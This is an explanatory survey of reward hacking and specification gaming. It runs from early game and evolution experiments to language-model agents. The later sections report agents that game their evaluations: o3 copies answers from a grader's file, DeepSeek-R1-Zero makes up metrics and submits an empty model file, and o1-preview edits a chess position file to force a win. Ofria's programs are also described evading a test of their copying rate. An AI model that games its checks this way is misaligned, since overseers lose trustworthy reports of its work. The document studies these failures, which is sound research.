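The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will make the change or how much harm it would do. A loss of a millionth of a point counts as much as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. One reason is that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing score wouldn't reward it for doing so.

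A designer may also accept a much weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for a comparison between a reference policy and the policy that maximises the repaired reward. The maximising policy therefore can't be worse than the reference, which is often what a designer most wants to know, but the proof doesn't cover the other policies reached during optimisation.

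The effect of an error in the score depends on where the error is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of a model's outputs directly. If a bad output has a higher proxy reward than the best output, maximising the proxy can lead to hacking. If the bad output's proxy reward is middling, training can't end there, but it may stall near that output and take longer to reach a better one. The theorem about hackable pairs doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers need experiments to find out how often training goes wrong.

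### Stronger agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the best-known early experiments. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. To make the agents stronger, they mainly enlarged the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but they also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

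As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these switches phase transitions. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The researchers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely and average speed rose, although the stopped car made no progress.

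Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a given agent. In most cases it was clearly positive, even for agents that hacked the proxy, so a designer could not have dismissed these proxies as obviously poor. The highway example was the exception, with a negative correlation.

Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, for instance, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew the plane better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. In another Riverraid task, a larger network did no harm, but longer training eventually did.

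The results also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues count as a failure for a patient with little money. Many doctors would prefer to optimise the proxy. The traffic result is stronger evidence because hardly anyone would defend leaving a car on the ramp.

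Theory gives some support to the idea of a turning point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a family of output distributions in which a single parameter sets how strongly they favour a high proxy reward. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, as the parameter increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This matches the common pattern in which a proxy helps at first and then does damage. But the theorem does not cover increases in network size, so it doesn't explain the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found.

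More recent work on language models only partly supports the link between strength and hacking. In an experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a measure of hacking was 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Visible hacking appeared only in models that, when probed, also showed some grasp of how the evaluator worked.

*SpecBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long programming tasks, found the opposite trend. It measures hacking as the gap between an agent's score on tests it can see and its score on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The results may differ because the extra ability was useful for different things. Small networks could already merge a car, so a larger network had little left to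 gain except through the flaw. The weaker models in *SpecBench* could not build the whole program properly, and more ability helped them do so.

Comparisons between language models are also hard to interpret, because models of different sizes usually differ in training, prompting and architecture too. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from them. The type of training may matter more than size, since models whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). Pan and colleagues showed that greater strength can make a harmless proxy harmful, but they did not show that this usually happens.

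### Why flaws are often easier to reach

Dharna and colleagues point out that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. An optimiser has no built-in preference for flaws, but flaws have an advantage because of how a search begins and what it can reach from there.

An intended solution usually has to meet many conditions at once, while the score checks only some of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the boat starts out steering at random and has an even chance of getting each turn right. If a lap of the ring needs 5 correct turns in a row, the boat will complete one about once in 32 attempts. If finishing the course needs 50, the boat will finish about once in a quadrillion attempts. Training can only reinforce behaviour that has already occurred, and the boat will have scored on the ring many times before it first reaches the finish line.

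Each reward for a lap then makes another lap more likely, so the boat spends more time near the ring and less time exploring the course. Leaving the ring also gives up points immediately, while the prize for finishing comes much later, if at all. The boat can therefore get stuck circling even if the designer has made the prize large enough that finishing would score more.

Experiments with language models suggest that whether a model hacks depends partly on how easy honest work is by comparison. *From Rebound to Remedy* examines models that start solving tasks legitimately during training but later return to hacking. When the researchers gave them easier tasks, Phi-4-mini-instruct never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer tasks correctly, still did. The researchers also limited how many correct answers could count towards each training update. As they lowered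 the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner. This is good evidence that models return to hacking when legitimate work earns too little reward, since the researchers changed the supply of reward directly.

*Countdown-Code* reports a related pattern that is harder to interpret. Two models began cheating when the true reward stopped rising, as one would expect if they could no longer improve honestly. Two others began cheating as the true reward fell, so the cheating may have caused the fall.

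Some flaws are hard to exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, models cheated less often on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one. The researchers attribute this to successful hacks also being more difficult on the harder problems. The highway flaw was also harder to find than the intended behaviour, since small networks learned to merge and only larger ones learned to stop on the ramp.

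Flaws that are hard to find may be more dangerous, because the score looks sound until an agent is strong enough to exploit it. Skalse and colleagues worry about simple behaviours that do well on the true reward but poorly on the proxy. An agent may learn these early, which could lead people to trust the proxy before further training makes the agent's behaviour worse. Anyone who had tested the average-speed score only on small networks would have seen cars merging properly and had little reason to change the score.

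## Games that pay for something other than winning

OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark meant to measure how well learning programs race. The game's scoring code, which worked as written, gives points for hitting targets along the course but no direct reward for finishing it. This hardly matters for most human players, because anyone who races passes the targets on the way.

The boat that OpenAI trained repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track as it circled in a lagoon. None of this lowered its score enough to matter. On average it scored 20 percent more than human players, so anyone who saw only the benchmark results would have thought it was an excellent racer.

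Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote OpenAI's post about the boat, suggested three remedies. The agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could judge its episodes or share control with it, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, such as one for finishing, from what those games usually reward.

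They conceded that these methods might have faults too, and gave examples for the last one. An agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road never matters much, even when the stakes are high. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also wrongly give a high value to some unusual situations, which an agent could then exploit. A boat that only imitates people will not learn to race better than they do. The post doesn't report testing any of the three methods on the boat.

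*Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers the boat. It classes the case as a failure of specification, which fits. A second, machine-assigned label is for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. That label is misleading, because the boat was maximising the score OpenAI had given it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Almost two decades earlier, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledge that their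 reward function had encouraged this.

The agent can earn more points by circling than by riding to the goal. Suppose it earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle of radius r around the start, its distance from the goal varies between 1,000 − r and 1,000 + r metres, so each lap earns 2r points. With a radius of 50 metres, ten laps earn as much as riding to the goal, and the agent can then keep circling. Circles of a certain size are also physically very stable on a bicycle, which must have made them easy to keep up for an agent still learning to balance.

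Potential-based shaping would fix this, because the agent would then lose as much reward by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding closer. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their agent to the goal. About twenty years later, Le and Chung showed that with newer learning algorithms, a single agent could reach it without any shaping.

The bicycle's reward was easier to fix than the boat's because the designers could already measure what they wanted, which was arrival at the goal. The reward for getting closer only aided learning, so they could change or drop it, whereas the misleading points in CoastRunners were the game's own score.

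### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

Road Runner is an Atari game in which a bird runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. The designers of the game presumably wanted players to survive and move on to new levels. Agents have learned to die on purpose instead. If the bird dies at the right moment, the game makes it repeat part of level 1, where an agent of modest ability earns more points than it would on level 2. (Programs evolved to play Q*bert, another Atari game, have also stayed on one level to collect points.)

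This differs from the boat's loop because dying raises the agent's score only while it is bad at level 2. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call this strategy a local optimum, meaning it is better than all similar strategies but not the best available. They think a human player would never get stuck there. But level 2 takes a long time to master, and an agent that keeps returning to level 1 gets little practice at it.

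Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths by having a person share control, an approach close to OpenAI's second remedy. They counted any death on level 1 as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the game in slow motion and replaced dangerous actions with safe ones before they took effect. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent from then on.

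The bird rarely died at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision. Videos of the agent showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual trick, but that the agent had found another. The bird ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The screen looks different when the bird is up there, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The agent needed no information about the Blocker to find this trick. It tried many things at random, and training reinforced the deaths that the Blocker missed and that brought more points.

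Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. The average death rate fell from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000, compared with one every 200 without supervision. This still fell short of their goal of no deaths at all.

Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler repair, in which the agent received a penalty for dying but nobody blocked its actions after the initial period of human supervision. The penalty was much larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so it could no longer gain by dying to replay the level, yet the deaths continued. They investigated the same problem in Pong, where they had forbidden the agent to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. Once the agent had stopped making that mistake, further training probably caused it to forget what it had learned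 about the penalty, and it had to make the mistake again to relearn it. If something similar happened in Road Runner, correcting the score removed the incentive to die but did not reliably stop the agent from dying.

Human supervision is also expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time it takes as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

A rare exploit takes much more human time to supervise than a common one. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a forbidden move about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted such a move only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had behaved this well from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

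Clark and Amodei's guess that a little feedback would have stopped the boat could still be right. The boat circled constantly and anyone could see it, whereas the bird could die in many ways, some of which looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data.

### Tetris on pause

The programmer Tom Murphy built a game-playing program that used a scoring function inferred from a short recording of a person playing, rather than one he wrote himself. He described the method in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013). The paper was published on 1 April in the proceedings of a humorous conference, but the program was real.

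The Nintendo Entertainment System has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and a game stores values such as the player's position and score at fixed locations in it. Murphy assumed that winning means some of these numbers go up. His program searched the recording for numbers that tended to rise, and it could also combine several in order of importance. In Super Mario Bros., for example, going from the fourth level of world 1 to the first level of world 2 lowers the level number, but it counts as progress if the world number is ranked first. A second program tried sequences of button presses on a simulated console and chose those that raised the numbers most.

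This worked well in the early levels of Super Mario Bros., where progress mostly means moving to the right. It worked badly in The Karate Kid, where the player has to reduce an opponent's health, because the inferred score could only count numbers that rise. The program's fighter sometimes faced away from his opponent or threw punches when nobody was near.

Murphy's program did even worse at Tetris. The player has to fit falling pieces together into complete rows, which then disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The program never completed a row, and Murphy judged its stacking worse than random. He suspects that this was because the game gives a few points for placing any piece, so dropping pieces quickly looked like progress. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused it and left it paused.

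The program chose among possible futures, and by then the ones in which play continued were about to end in defeat. Pausing kept the game's numbers where they were and may even have registered as slight progress. Murphy noticed similar pauses in the game Bubble Bobble and suggested that some numbers in memory, such as the current position in the music, keep rising while a game is paused.

In Bubble Bobble, pausing helped. In one difficult spot the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until its random search found a good sequence of moves. It then resumed the game and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy was reluctant to ban the pause button and proposed letting the program skip a turn instead. A ban would have prevented the strange ending in Tetris, but the program would still have stacked pieces just as badly, which was the larger failure and had a different cause.

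### Creatures that fall over

Simulated evolution can change an animal's body as well as its behaviour, so it has more ways to raise a score. Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, bred simulated animals made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own accounts of such experiments, describes his first attempt to breed animals that could move over land. He scored each one by its average ground speed over a simulated life of ten seconds. He had hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the animals became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which kept them moving for longer.

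A tall body helps because a falling pole moves its centre sideways by about half its height. If the score is based on how fast the body's centre moves, a pole 20 metres tall can average 1 metre per second over ten seconds without taking a step, and a pole twice as tall can average twice as much, so evolution favoured height. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to use up the energy stored in its starting position before he began to measure its speed. Falling then added nothing to the score, whatever the creature's height, and Sims went on to breed creatures that walked.

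Peter Krčah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that would jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues describe two attempts to measure jump height.

Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced what he wanted, creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But some runs produced a tall tower that stood still. If weight is spread evenly through the body, the centre of gravity of a 15-centimetre jumper reaches about 14.5 centimetres, while that of a motionless 30-centimetre tower is already at 15 centimetres.

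For the second attempt, Krčah picked the block that was closest to the ground at the start and scored each creature by the greatest height that this block reached. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block stayed on the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. When Krčah watched them, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a heavy head on top of a long thin pole, and its foot was the block being measured. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

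### Patching one flaw at a time

An optimiser's behaviour reveals only the highest-scoring flaw it has found so far. Suppose the intended jump earns 10 points and three tricks earn 70, 40 and 20. The designer sees the 70-point trick and forbids it, and the next run may find the 40-point one. The intended jump scores highest only after the designer has found and removed all three tricks, and each round takes another training run and somebody to watch the result.

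This still understates how hard patching is, because it assumes the list of tricks stays the same. Krčah's second measure rewarded a somersault that was no use under his first, since a falling pole's centre of gravity is highest at the start.

Krčah could also have scored the gap between the ground and whichever block was lowest at each moment, but this third measure might have had the same problem. The somersaulting creature would have earned very little, because its head was down when its foot was up. But a tall creature could have earned points without jumping by pulling its legs up and dropping, which would briefly leave every part of it clear of the ground. A taller creature would have earned more points this way.

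Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. He scored the candidates with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, and the next results had very low energy but broke another law of physics. The physicists then gave up on the project.

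Another researcher, Charles Ofria, closed a loophole after several attempts. He was studying small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

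Ofria then varied the inputs so that the test resembled the normal environment. Programs evolved that randomized whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then spread faster. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This checked directly for the increase he wanted to prevent, whereas the earlier tests had checked a program's behavior once, in a separate environment.

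The repairs that lasted removed the source of the unwanted points. Sims removed the energy that let animals score by falling, so it didn't matter how an animal fell. Subtracting points for riding away from the goal removes the gain from every closed loop, including loops that no bicycle has tried yet. Krčah's second measure dealt with the tower he had seen, and the Blocker learned from deaths that a person had prevented, so both left other exploits possible. But a designer can remove the source of unwanted points only after working out what it is, and that usually means watching the behaviour.

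A high score doesn't always look suspicious enough to make researchers watch the agent's behavior. Most researchers would look at the creature after an almost tenfold improvement in jumping, but the boat in CoastRunners beat human players by 20 percent, which is about what one might hope for from a good racing agent.

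## Games and simulations with bugs in the program

In 2018 a program scored nearly a million points at the Atari game Q*bert by triggering an error in the game's code that kept awarding points after the level was over. The best published result had been about 24,000. The code of CoastRunners worked as written, but in most of the cases below, which date from the 1990s to 2018, an optimiser exploited a mistake in a program to raise a score.

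### Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the level ends once every cube has changed. Enemies, including one called Coily that looks like a purple spring, chase the player.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play this and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, a simple form of simulated evolution from the 1970s. Each network had about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine which action it picks. Each round of training had four steps.

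1. Make 798 altered copies of the current network by adding random noise to its parameters.
2. Let each copy play one game, and record its score.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Build the next network from a weighted average of those 50, where the copy in place i gets a weight proportional to log(50.5) − log(i).

The best copy gets about 8 percent of the weight and the fiftieth about 0.02 percent. Since the weights depend only on how the copies rank by score, a winning score of a million has no more influence than one that beats the runner-up by a single point.

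Each training run used 400 processors for 10 hours. In every round, 399 of them played two games each while the last one tested the current network. A thousand rounds would come to about 800,000 games. The researchers let a game continue after the player lost a life, so networks could learn strategies spanning several lives, but they stopped it after 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes.

One of the resulting networks collected some points and then appeared to stop trying to finish the level. It waited until Coily was right next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, which earned points, and the network repeated this over and over.

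The two published accounts differ on whether this jump loses the player a life. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player loses a life, but killing Coily brings enough points to earn a new one. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game does not count the jump as a lost life, and that this was a known bug. Players of the game support the second account. The Q*bert page of Atari Compendium, a hobbyist site, lists an almost identical trick on the other side of the pyramid that does not lose the player a life. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player also says that no life is lost, and that the trick works every time.

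How we should classify the exploit depends on whether the game deducts a life when the player dies. If it does, and the player earns the life back with points, the rules worked as written, but the metric is flawed because it awards more points for killing an enemy than a life is worth. If it doesn't, the exploit relies on a bug. The players' reports make a bug more likely.

Another network finished the first level and then kept jumping, apparently at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the cubes blink and kept adding points, which reached nearly a million by the time limit. The game's counter goes no higher than 99,999, so it must have rolled over to zero about nine times. The rollovers did not lower the network's score in training, which used a running total of rewards instead of the number on the screen.

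Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the level failed to end. Some players suspected the emulator, the program that imitates an Atari console on a modern computer, but a forum member reproduced the glitch on a real console. The glitch requires a brief pause between finishing the level and the next jump.

In 2020 a contributor to another thread, started by LS650 (2018), proposed a cause but had not tested it. The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in the memory locations just before the countdown that ends a level. If Coily lands in a row below the bottom of the pyramid, the game may keep writing his position over the countdown, which then never reaches zero. If this is right, the exploit is close to tampering, because the network's moves corrupt a number that determines how long the points keep coming. "Bug" is the safer label until somebody inspects the game's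 memory while the cubes are blinking.

### What the Q*bert average hides

After training, the researchers tested each network in 30 games, which they varied slightly by making the network wait for up to 30 moves at the start. They reported that the network that found the blinking cubes had a mean score of 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050, and scored low in 22 of its 30 games.

These figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened. The 30 games together earned

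30 × 263,242 = 7,897,260 points.

Suppose that the 22 low games averaged 5,000 points. They then contributed 110,000 points between them, and the other eight games must have averaged about 973,000. A split like this has a standard deviation of about

√(8/30 × 22/30) × (973,000 − 5,000) ≈ 428,000,

which is close to the reported figure. On this estimate, eight games supplied almost 99 percent of the points. A typical game earned a few thousand, and probably none came anywhere near 263,242.

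The average score is therefore a poor guide to which network plays best. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tested an evolution strategy developed at OpenAI, and its best network scored 12,775 in all 30 of its games. The network with the glitch has an average about twenty times as high, but its median, or middle score, is almost certainly lower.

A reader could have noticed something odd from the mean and standard deviation alone. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives about −170,000, an impossible score, so the results can't be spread evenly around the average. But an uneven spread doesn't prove there is a bug. In Breakout, one of the same team's networks averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158. It had learned to tunnel through the bricks, a legitimate trick that worked from some starting conditions and failed quickly from others.

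The training method may have contributed to this unevenness. Each copy played only one game per round, so a copy that got lucky could rank as high as one that played well every time. A very large spread around a benchmark average is a reason to look at the individual games, but readers can't see that spread in a table that gives only the mean.

### Errors in simulated physics

In a simulation, the scoring code is often a short formula that takes its numbers from a much longer physics program. If that program has a bug, a correct formula can produce a wrong score.

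Robert Feldt encountered this problem in 1997, when he used simulated evolution to write software for stopping aircraft. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes how a landing aircraft hooks onto a cable and a control program sets a new brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable that unroll. A simulator calculates the forces and the aircraft's position. The scoring code then adds penalties if the aircraft runs past 335 metres, if the cable or the hook carries too much force, or if the pilot experiences more than 2.8 g (2.8 times the acceleration due to gravity). A perfect control program would have a total penalty of zero.

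Lehman and colleagues recount that Feldt expected a long search, but evolution produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. When the force on the hook was too large for the simulator to store, the number rolled over to zero, much as the counter does in Q*bert. A program could therefore avoid the penalty for braking too hard by braking with enormous force, which would have wrecked a real aircraft.

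A basic physics calculation could have exposed the error. To stop from speed v within distance d, an aircraft must slow down at an average rate of v²/(2d). The fastest aircraft in Feldt's task arrived at 100 metres per second, so stopping within 335 metres required an average of about 15 metres per second squared, or 1.5 g, which no aircraft can achieve with zero force on its hook. The experiment Feldt published in 1998 gives a better idea of how hard the task was, since the best of its 80 programs still failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings.

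Feldt's penalties, the f in f(o(s)), were sound, but a bug in the program that supplied the forces gave f the wrong input. Feldt warns that the environment used to judge candidates is "a single point of failure" because an error there affects every program that evolution produces.

Karl Sims, whose first simulated land animals scored by falling over, had similar trouble when he evolved simulated swimmers in the early 1990s. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances the simulation in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This is accurate enough for slow movements but not for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

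A weight on a spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity and ω (omega) a number that is larger the faster it swings. Its energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and without friction this should never change. One Euler step of length h replaces x with x + hv, and v with v − hω²x. If we put the new values into the formula for energy, the mixed terms cancel and leave

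new energy = (1 + h²ω²) × old energy.

Every step therefore adds energy, and it adds more when the weight swings faster. Suppose the simulator takes 100 steps per second. A weight that swings back and forth once per second gains about 0.4 percent per step, which makes its energy 1.5 times as large after a second. A weight that swings five times per second gains almost 10 percent per step, which makes its energy about 12,000 times as large after a second. Simulated water would absorb some of this energy, but the larger gain from fast movement explains why evolution favoured twitching.

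Sims's jumping creatures exploited another bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. After Sims fixed these errors, evolution produced creatures that moved without breaking the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that adjusted its own precision. The simulator took shorter time steps for bodies with many cells, which it estimated to be less stable, and longer ones for small bodies. The robots ended up with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered a collision and pushed them out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team responded by setting a larger minimum size, adding more damping on contact with the ground and changing how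 the simulator chose its time steps.

The sinking was a bug in the simulation, like the twitching. But this case is closer to tampering than Sims's was, because a robot's body determined how accurately the simulator tested it. The robots were free to evolve any shape, but nobody had intended the shape to make the measurement less accurate.

### Broken programs that pass their tests

GenProg, a 2009 system, uses simulated evolution to repair faulty software. It scores each candidate repair by how many tests the program then passes, so the tests are the scoring code. In the conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, described how this scoring went wrong. His examples include gaps, bugs and tampering.

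MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which is never out of order. The tests worked as written, but the metric had a gap because they did not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

GenProg did something similar on one of its first tasks, repairing a web server with a security hole in the function that receives data from users. It was given five tests of normal use, such as fetching a web page, and it removed the vulnerable function. When the researchers added a sixth test, it produced a good repair.

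A bug in the scoring code appeared when researchers applied GenProg to PHP, a programming language. One program passed each test result to another as a number, but the two used different binary digits for the answer, so a version of PHP that always crashed could register as passing.

The clearest case of tampering involved a test that compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the answer file and output nothing, so the comparison found no difference. Lehman and colleagues report that many perfect candidates then suddenly appeared, because the missing file also gave the rest of the population full marks. When every candidate has the same score, evolution cannot select the better ones, so the deletion made the score useless for finding a repair.

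The comparison also had a bug, since it should have reported an error when the file was missing. Fixing that would have removed the reward for deleting the file. Storing the answers where candidates could not change them would have prevented edits as well as deletion. Lenat similarly protected part of Eurisko's code from the program's own rules.

GenProg also got around a limit on processor time, which the researchers had imposed to catch programs that run forever. Some candidate programs slept indefinitely, which uses hardly any processor time. The limit measured processor time correctly, so this was another gap in what the researchers checked for.

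Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program could pass a test, or one that loops forever or always crashes. These checks take much less computation than a run of evolution. A program with no output would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test, and one that always crashes would have exposed the confusion over PHP. Neither would have revealed that the answer file was unprotected, because neither deletes anything.

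### A tic-tac-toe move that crashed the opponents

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board for the students in his AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. One entry was a neural network that had evolved by playing. Its move encoding let it choose squares extremely far from the centre, and it evolved to open with such a move because doing so won many games. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

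One move could do this to a program that stores the whole board as a grid. Such a program needs a trillion cells to cover a square board a million squares wide. At one byte per cell, that takes a terabyte, far more memory than any student's computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed room for just one more entry.

Lehman and colleagues group this case with software bugs. The bug was in the opponents' programs. The tournament's scoring code was correct, since the move was legal on an unlimited board and a crashed program loses. Miikkulainen presumably wanted students to write programs that play well, and relative to that goal, the win exploits a gap in the metric. If a student only wanted to win the tournament, the network did what the student wanted.

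### Optimisers as bug-finders

Lehman and colleagues describe exploits like these as "unintended debugging". They argue that exploits frustrate researchers but reveal faults that would otherwise stay in the software. One example is the bug in Q*bert that makes the pyramid blink. They write that even the game's original developers were unaware of it after decades of play.

That claim needs some qualification, because the developers in question had worked on a different version of the game and had no special knowledge of the Atari code. Two players also recall seeing the glitch on their own consoles, one of them repeatedly, though neither knew how to trigger it. The search seems to have turned a rare accident into something people could repeat and study. It helped that the search played a huge number of games, and that an evolving network may keep jumping after it finishes a level, when most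 people wait out of habit for the next one.

In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) tried to make deliberate use of this by analysing 400 evolved control programs for the aircraft brakes to find problems in the requirements. None of the programs overloaded the cable, for instance, which suggested that a weaker and possibly cheaper cable might do. Many failed near the combinations of weight and speed for which the requirements gave a maximum hook force, so Feldt proposed asking the client whether a continuous rule would be better. Lehman and colleagues credit his work with helping to establish search-based software engineering, a field that uses optimisers for tasks such as testing.

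The evidence for using optimisers to find bugs is mostly anecdotal. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the examples show that searches can uncover obscure faults, but not how often this happens or how searches compare with ordinary testing. Finding an exploit also doesn't explain what causes it. Players of Q*bert had to experiment to learn about the pause, and the only explanation for the glitch is still an untested theory.

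Optimisers exploit only bugs that raise the score, but they can also work around other bugs and so hide them. In 1996 David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and found that evolution was taking five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, it slowly swung its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, which turned the whole robot a little. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution had found another way to turn the robot, and the researchers noticed the bug only because this took so long.

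## Language-model agents that alter the game or its scorer

A program that plays Q*bert can exploit a bug in the game only by pressing buttons. A language-model agent usually works at a command line instead. The model writes a command, a supporting program runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model has finished. The agent can run new programs and can list, read and change the files on its computer, which may include the scoring code or the correct answers.

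In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of data-processing and programming tasks, the agent had to pick out certain ID numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found a grader's file in the task folder that already listed the numbers and copied them in two commands. In another task, the agent had to train a small prediction model in five stages and report how well the model performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, which only looked for three numbers in a report and for a file that was supposed to contain the trained model. So the agent made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

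Both agents exploited gaps in the metric. The checks worked as written but didn't test whether the agent had done the work. An agent that can read the scoring code can often edit it too, so tampering is only a small step further. GenProg's simulated evolution found that it could delete an answer file only through random changes, while a language model can read the code and work out which change would raise its score.

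### A chess position in a text file

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this with chess in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human player. Each model sent its moves to a small game program, which kept the current position in a text file. Some models edited the file to give Stockfish a hopeless position, and Stockfish resigned. This was input tampering, because the program that decided the result read a position that had not been reached through play.

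OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by means other than normal play in 45 of its 122 games (37 percent) and succeeded in 7. DeepSeek's R1 also tried this unprompted, though less often. Both are reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack this training, tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

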